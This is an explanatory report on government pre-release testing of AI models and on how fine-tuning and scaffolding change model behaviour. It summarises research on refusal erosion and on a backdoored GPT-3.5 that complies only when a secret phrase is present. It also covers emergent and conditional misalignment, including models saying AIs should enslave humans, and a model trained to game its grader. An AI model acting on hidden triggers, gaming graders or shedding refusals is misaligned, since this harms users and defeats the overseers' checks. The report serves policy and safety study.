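# Government review of how AI models are deployed

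## Models, the products built on them, and what pre-release tests examine

In a government review of AI deployment, a public authority, or someone acting for it, examines an AI product as an organisation uses it. The review covers the product's instructions, its connections to other software, the people who supervise it and the company responsible for it. Governments more often test the AI models underlying such products, usually in the weeks before release. As of December 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom each have a body that tests models in this way, and both bodies rely on developers to provide their models voluntarily.

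People at work rarely use an AI model exactly as its developer released it. Another company has usually rented the model, adjusted it, connected it to a customer's data and sold the result under its own name. Some risks arise only at that stage, so a test of the original model would miss them.

### An email assistant and its parts

Suppose a small software company sells an email assistant to accountancy practices. The assistant runs on a *model* that the company rents from a large laboratory. A model is a trained AI, a very long list of numbers (the weights) used to turn incoming text into outgoing text. The laboratory that trained the model is the *developer*. The software company, which builds a product on someone else's model, is the *integrator*, and the accountancy practice that uses the product is the *deployer*. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a hospital builds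 an assistant for its own staff.

The integrator first writes standing instructions telling the model to answer in the house style, never promise a refund, and copy in a partner on anything about tax. These instructions don't change the model's weights. The integrator then *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand of the practice's old letters. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and it can weaken the refusals that the developer trained in. Finally, the integrator connects the assistant to the client folders and the mail server and gives it permission to send messages. *Scaffolding* is the software that lets the model search those folders, keep notes on a long thread and check its own drafts without changing the model. Once the assistant can send messages and move files over many steps with little human input, it is an *agent*.

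An *AI system* is a model together with its instructions, tools, data access, filters and human supervision. The particular combination in one product is its *deployment configuration*. Another integrator could put the same model into a homework tutor that opens no files and sends no mail, and would face different risks. The accountancy assistant may also have several configurations, since one practice requires a person to press "send" and another lets the software answer clients overnight. A *substantial modification* is a change by an integrator so great that an earlier approval or assessment no longer covers the product.

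This assistant might attach one client's accounts to a message meant for another, or carry out commands that an outsider has hidden in an email. Its fine-tuned model might comply with a request that the original model would have refused. None of these failures requires a model with unusual ability.

### How a government pre-release test works

In the United States, the work falls mainly to a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2026, but is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST has also replaced "AI" with "SI" in its description of the office's job.

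A test begins with an agreement between the centre and a developer. In May, NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The centre had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Signing is optional, and Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to join.

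Evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one customers will get. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. Evaluators also test the safeguards. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) lists red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weak points, and tests of how someone might get around the safety measures.

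President Trump opened a second US channel on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave a group of security agencies and departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, to measure AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days.

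The order counts those 30 days back from a developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get a model early. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. The difference matters a little for customers, because the government gets its turn with the model before even the early-access group starts building with it.

The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it, so what is known about how it works comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing such sources, reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and not open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to public release as possible. The framework limits which employees can use a model during the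 review, keeps the model in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of who opens it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. Axios also reported that "state of the art" and national security risk are not clearly defined, though both terms help determine which models the framework covers.

Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, describes tests of hacking ability, though the official she quotes gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. CAISSI has a wider remit. It leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with the centre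 to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it.

The order mostly lets agencies discuss test results with developers. Officials may share assessments with developers, and they work with developers to choose the trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. NIST describes the May agreements as a way to drive voluntary product improvements. Developers decide whether to patch the vulnerabilities that testing finds, and some have done so. Carvao notes that, by the centre's own account, its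 earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

Outsiders see very little of this. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The version PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The draft on uplift came out two weeks later, so the centre still publishes at least on method. The framework itself was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News's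 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy affects how far the results can be trusted. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors while leaving the final decision to the agencies.

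The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes its job as testing the most advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse. The institute depends on companies, mostly American, for early access to models. Earlier this year the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it before release, but in October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request.

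### Whether either body tests what customers build

On the public evidence, neither CAISSI nor the British institute tests the products built on models. CAISSI's listed tasks include making agreements with developers and evaluators and measuring capabilities, but nothing about the products that other companies make from the models. The Reuters account of the British institute is shorter, but it also concerns the developers' most advanced models.

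Two American activities could be mistaken for reviews of products built on AI models. NIST's May agreements with developers allow for "post-deployment assessment" as well as testing before release. That phrase appears in a sentence about evaluating the developers' models, so it probably means assessing the same model again after it has gone on sale. The centre also evaluates models that are already public, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June with downloadable weights. Such an evaluation can help an integrator choose a model, but it doesn't assess a product running on that model, such as an email assistant.

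The framework is secret, but its timing makes it unlikely to include a check on customers' products. During the government's 30-day review, the integrator has not yet received the model, written its instructions, chosen its fine-tuning examples or decided which folders to open to it, so the configuration a reviewer would need to see does not exist. A pre-release test could at most try some of the many likely configurations.

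The order treats businesses further down the line as recipients. It directs the Homeland Security Department to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It doesn't provide for any review of how a rural hospital then sets up the model. The selection of trusted partners might have included such a review, since it is the only point where officials consider who will use a model, but there are no public criteria for it. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, treats the missing criteria as a competitive matter for the firm's clients, a question of who gets the new model first.

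The framework leaves out open models, even though these are the models an integrator can alter most freely, since it holds the weights.

### Review, monitoring and liability

In a *deployment-context review*, a public authority, or someone acting for it, examines a particular deployment configuration, its setting and the company responsible for it. With the email assistant, the examiner would look at the system the accountancy practice is about to switch on, including the fine-tuned weights, the folders it can access, whether a person approves outgoing mail, and who at the software company is responsible when it goes wrong. Depending on the law, the examiner might ask for changes or withhold approval. The review would naturally take place before launch and again after a substantial modification.

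Monitoring after launch means keeping logs, counting the messages that went to the wrong client and reporting the serious cases. It catches problems that nobody thought of beforehand, but only after they have happened at least once. The United States has moved in this direction for developers. Reuters reported that the president's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. It is unclear whether a software company whose assistant leaks a client's tax return would have to report anything under that rule, since it developed no model.

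Liability comes later still and determines who pays or faces prosecution after harm has occurred. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That does not cover an integrator who was merely careless, so the injured client would have to pursue the integrator through contract, negligence or data protection law. The prospect of a lawsuit may well make integrators more careful, but it gives no public official a reason to examine the assistant before it runs.

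Review, incident reporting and liability can support one another. A reported incident may prompt a new review, and the file from a review may be used as evidence in court. But they require different things of the state, and a government can have incident reporting and a liability rule without having examined any product.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case for looking beyond the model. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety make sense only when a context of use is specified.

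Their main example is phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into opening a malicious link or file. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails and tailored them to individuals using public information. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It mentions a project and an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model. To make a model refuse all phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, which would also prevent marketing and many other legitimate uses.

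Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request. The person making it controls which facts the model receives, and a malicious person will leave out any that would reveal the harm. So any rule that developers train into the model will let some harmful requests through and block some innocent ones, however well they train it. Users can also trick models out of their safety training, which Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might fix. That fix would not solve the problem of missing context, because a request with its context removed breaks no rule.

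They make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, and about disinformation, where an honest news summary becomes misleading once somebody adds the wrong frame. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want third parties to lead it, because a developer that builds the best hacking tool it can from its own model may discover something it would prefer not to know. Government tests of models with their safeguards removed fit that recommendation fairly well. Their example, an AI system that could automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish, was hypothetical in 2024, and events since then have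 strengthened the case for such testing. Days before Rozen's August 2026 report on the new US tests, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

The essay also does not argue directly for reviewing integrators. It is mainly about misuse, and its argument is, by its own account, probably weaker for accidents and for prompt injection, the hidden-command trick described above, which are the email assistant's main problems. The essay adds that others have made the case for looking at system and context to prevent accidents. Older branches of engineering take that approach for granted. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it handles frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it applies. In a factory the people at risk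 are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a reliable way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

McDermid and colleagues report from experience that certifying parts without knowing their use is awkward. An electric motor for a car might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and an analyst who does not know which has to work through every arrangement. That is harder than analysing an actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so certifying one without knowing its use should be harder still.

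However, safety engineers also worry about common mode failures, in which many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a design. Thousands of products may share one model, and a flaw in its weights is cheaper to find and fix once, at the developer, than thousands of times at the integrators.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2 May 2024). He thinks they make several important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it is sometimes reasonable to act at the level of the model, while other measures belong at the level of the system or the deployment context. He adds that deciding where a measure belongs takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either level do not help.

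Although their titles suggest sharper disagreement, both sides accept that context matters and that some measures belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor name sexual abuse material involving children as a case for refusal in the model itself, because the content is wrong however it is used. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but have since corrected this. They now say that a model has no information about consent, so the only available rule is to refuse all intimate imagery, and that many developers reasonably accept that drawback. This is very close to O'Keefe's position that a crude rule in the model can be worth having even though it ignores context.

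Part of the dispute is over what "property" means. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell that a model is safe by examining the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether it is ever sensible to intervene at the model level. One can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. They still disagree about the starting presumption. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor start from defences outside the model and treat model-level measures as exceptions that need a special reason. O'Keefe starts from neither level and would decide case by case.

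O'Keefe's version seems easier to defend for government testing, though it still leaves most of the email assistant's problems outside the test. Evaluators can investigate once, at the developer before release, whether a model gives a novice real help with an attack on a power grid. The integrator and the accountancy practice are responsible for deciding whether the assistant should be able to send a client's accounts to a stranger without asking anyone. The fine-tuned refusals fall between these two cases. The developer put them in the model, where O'Keefe would say they sometimes belong, but fine-tuning on the integrator's few thousand old letters may have removed some of them.

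## Fine-tuning after release and the weakening of safety training

A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to. The developer shows it many such requests paired with refusals, then rewards it for answers that people judge safe. Each round adjusts the model's weights slightly until a refusal becomes the most likely reply. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's grammar and factual knowledge, not on a separate list of forbidden topics, so fine-tuning can disturb them too.

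The arithmetic of fine-tuning gives refusals no protection. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights as the developer released them. Each of the $m$ examples consists of standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the integrator wants. The sum is large when the model assigns low probability to the wanted answers. It covers only the integrator's own examples, so if none of them pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a change that destroys the model's refusals does not increase the sum. A change that makes the model more compliant may even reduce it, since the assistant does what the user asked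 in every example.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data might weaken safety training because neural networks tend to forget earlier training when they learn something new, and because training for helpfulness conflicts with training for caution. They also suspect that safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to the model.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had released. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the grade for the most harmful answers.

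| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no toxic content, written to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
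| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The figures from before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

The harmless datasets matter most for an ordinary integrator. Qi and colleagues made only one training pass through each of them, and for Llama they used the officially recommended settings. The damage was much smaller than from the malicious data, but the share of harmful requests that got the worst grade of answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo still rose from about one in 18 to about one in three. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Fraud and malware were among the categories where both models weakened most consistently, and fraud would particularly concern an accountancy practice.

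Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data helps. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusal examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Increasing the number of refusals from 500 to 1,000 did not lower the rate further.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow task

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. In February 2025 researchers described a more surprising effect, which they named *emergent misalignment*, in which a fine-tuned model misbehaves towards users who ask for nothing harmful. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users intend.

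Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When the researchers asked it questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended something illegal. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

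The 20% figure probably overstates how often this would happen in general use, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns the intent implied by the answers, and that secretly adding a vulnerability to someone's program unasked implies bad intent. They also compared these models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while the compliant models did not show the broad misbehaviour.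 A test that only counts refusals, like the one with 330 instructions, could therefore pass a model with emergent misalignment.

Few integrators would train on sabotaged code, but many have files full of advice, some of it wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on synthetic data, with 6,000 questions in each of several fields and correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, and the subtle errors did slightly more damage than the obvious ones. A firm that fine-tuned a model on old letters containing outdated tax advice would be doing something worryingly similar, though its letters would mix good advice with bad and would have been written by people. Betley and colleagues note that incorrect data written by humans has also caused broad misalignment,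 but the affected models became incoherent as well, which customers would probably notice sooner.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the main evidence that emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports implied. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, which again became misaligned, and on 12 open models. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices made in training) and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible overall.

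Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment came late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by the eighth of 40 steps, while it still behaved like its twin, and became misaligned after that. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had concluded that early stopping would not work for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because skill and misalignment did not separate cleanly enough during training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested far more models, so their result deserves more weight, but an integrator can only use it by testing the model for misalignment at several points during training. OpenAI's service did not offer those intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

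*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extends the finding to a few newer models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B all had lower alignment scores after training on the insecure code. GPT-4.1 is the newest closed commercial model in any of these experiments, and it is well behind OpenAI's current models. The link with size gives some reason to expect the effect in larger models too, though developers have had nearly two years to train against it.

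### Mixing in ordinary data

Real training sets rarely contain only harmful examples. In an objection included in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minder and colleagues argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, and found that the harmless examples often hid the problem. On the usual test questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Training a misaligned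 model afterwards on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the effect either.

The trigger can be innocent. In another experiment, the training data was 6,000 recipes, with poisonous fish dishes and normal recipes for everything else. A GPT-4o model trained on a set with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they felt bored on a fishing trip.

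In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless data to bad data can cause a problem that the bad data alone would not. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

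They propose a statistical explanation. The number task and the name Michael always occur together in the 5,000 lists, so the lists give no evidence of which one goes with German. Fine-tuning favours small changes to the weights, and the smallest change ties German mainly to the number task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The added lists have the same task but no Michael and no trace of German, so the name, which can come up in any conversation, becomes the better predictor of German.

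German is a harmless stand-in for worse habits. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of a model gaming its grader, under an instruction that asked for this. When they diluted these examples to a fifth of the data, the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction did not change. The effect is modest, the model was far smaller than most commercial ones, and the bad examples all shared a distinctive marker. The result still undermines the common safeguard of examining a batch of training data on its own and approving it if a model trained on it behaves well.

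### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Integrators fine-tune models in two ways, and the developer's role differs greatly between them. With a *hosted* service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own servers. The customer sends requests to that copy but never holds the weights. The developer can screen the examples, add examples of refusals, test the copy before the customer uses it, and shut it off later.

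Screening fine-tuning data has limits. In 2023 OpenAI's checks on its fine-tuning service stopped none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when they asked it to judge them, so a better screen was already possible. But no tool they tried flagged the ten examples written to look innocent, and screening for harmful content can't catch harmless data that weakens safety training. Screening also requires the developer to read its customers' files, such as the email assistant's letters about clients' taxes.

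OpenAI had the findings before publication and may well have tightened its checks since. Yet both the persona study and Dubiński's group used the service to train GPT models on the insecure code, which has been publicly known to cause misalignment since early 2025. Some harmful data may be impossible to detect by inspecting its contents. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers and deleted those with negative associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists could still become misaligned.

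Re-testing the fine-tuned model catches more than screening the training data, because it doesn't depend on recognising bad data. It would have caught the damage from Alpaca. It can still miss a model that behaves badly only under particular conditions. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase was present. On their standard test, it gave the most harmful grade of answer 4.2% of the time without the phrase, not far from the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% of the time with it.

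### Downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy on their own computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and Z.ai, explains that the developer can't see how people use the copies and can't recall them. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. The framework lists the erosion of safeguards by harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk in its own right. It also describes benefits of publishing weights, such as letting a hospital or bank keep sensitive data on its own premises and letting outside researchers examine the model directly.

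Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete hacking tools unaided, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. Fine-tuning can go further. Investigators for two US House committees estimated the cost of cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% at $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A company or a criminal gang could easily afford that.

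### American companies using Chinese open models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of the same investigation, which draw on documents and briefings from three American companies. The results give some idea of how many businesses now build on downloadable weights.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another, which Bot Mutiny describes as fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a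 larger system could take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cases like this are a practical problem for regulators, because a company can download, retrain and rename a model, and customers may have no way of knowing which developer's safety tests, if any, once applied.

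Spending figures are a poor measure of how widely Chinese models are used, since Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. According to the committees' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading open-model site. However, a downloaded model may not end up in a product, and three companies are a small sample. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, which would at least give buyers and inspectors a place to start.

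The chairmen are concerned about Chinese influence. The House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how their makers trained them and whether America offers an alternative. It doesn't mention whether customising a model weakened its safeguards, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Airbnb's models misbehave. The same question would apply to an American open model, since its developer would be equally unable to check how a customer's fine-tuning had changed it.

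### What a pre-release test could have predicted

An evaluator can learn a good deal about the effects of fine-tuning before a model goes on sale by fine-tuning it and testing the result. The deliberate removal of refusals is the easiest effect to predict. If the weights will be downloadable, an evaluator should assume that someone will remove them. The US centre already tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so it has measured much of what a model can do for a hacker without refusals. This weakens the loss of refusals as an argument for reviewing integrators, at least where the worry is hacking or weapons.

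The effects of fine-tuning on harmless data are harder to predict before release. An evaluator could have fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and Dolly and warned that ordinary fine-tuning would weaken its safety training. But the evaluator could only have guessed at the size of the damage, because it ranged from 12% to 19% across three harmless datasets and also varied with the training settings. The accountancy practice's letters are a fourth dataset, which the evaluator won't have. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare several ways of regulating companies that modify models. They also think that original developers are unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification. Under the EU AI Act, a modified model can count as a new one, for which the company that modified it is responsible, but EU officials have said they expect this to apply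 to very few companies that modify models.

Even complete knowledge of the fine-tuning data may not be enough to predict emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned in one of two runs that used the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed. No test of the original model could have predicted which run would misalign it, so someone has to test the weights after fine-tuning.

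Whoever tests for conditional misalignment also has to use the right prompts. The fish-recipe model would pass any general test, before or after release. Only prompts resembling its training data or its users' real messages would expose the problem. On a hosted service, the developer holds the training examples and could write such prompts from them, but if the weights were downloaded, only the integrator could.

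None of these laboratory experiments measured a finished product with its filters, permissions and human supervisors in place. Exposure also differs much between products. Airbnb's summariser processes support records, so losing the ability to refuse harmful requests may never matter there, while its assistant takes messages from anyone who books a room. But the tests are small enough for an integrator to run. Schreiber and Goldstein used another AI model to grade 720 short answers from each model they tested. A software company would need perhaps a few days to add a few hundred questions drawn from the email assistant's own traffic.

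## How tools and software around an unchanged model raise its abilities

An integrator can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. On its own, a language model can only read text and write a reply. Scaffolding, the tools and software around the model, lets it open files, run programs, and go back and fix mistakes.

The simplest common scaffold is a loop called ReAct. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line, and the model replies with an action to take. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the model to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the text it reads changes. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, describes a more elaborate scaffold called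 Triframe in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more compare the proposals. The program then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Tools make up for particular weaknesses in a model. A calculator does arithmetic exactly, a search engine finds facts the model never learned, and a debugger shows why a program crashed.

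Extra computing time lets an agent work longer on one attempt or make several separate attempts. Developers measure this time in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts will include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy with a hacking tool, which either gets into the target or doesn't, but much harder with tax advice.

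### The compute-equivalent gain

Five extra points on a maths test and five on a reading test may be very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted both into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. They take a model trained with compute $C$, add a technique and measure its new score. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach that score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

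$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

LATS is a scaffold that has a model write several possible next steps, test them and continue from the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put the training compute at about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for GPT-3.5 and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. By these estimates, the gain from LATS on this test was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. However, LATS can make up to 80 model calls where a direct answer takes one, because it tries five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each.

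| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
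| A second copy of the model grades 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

The last two rows include some fine-tuning because Davidson and colleagues counted every improvement made after the original training. Most techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

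These figures date from 2023 and are rough even for the models of that time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other people's published results. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool. For LATS on another benchmark, they estimated a gain of about 400 by drawing a line through two data points, and called the estimate very uncertain. The measure also fails for many agents, because if no plain model of any size can browse the web or run code, there is no $C'$ to put in the fraction. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different agent scaffolds on the same benchmark instead, and researchers have since done a good deal of this.

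### The same model in different scaffolds

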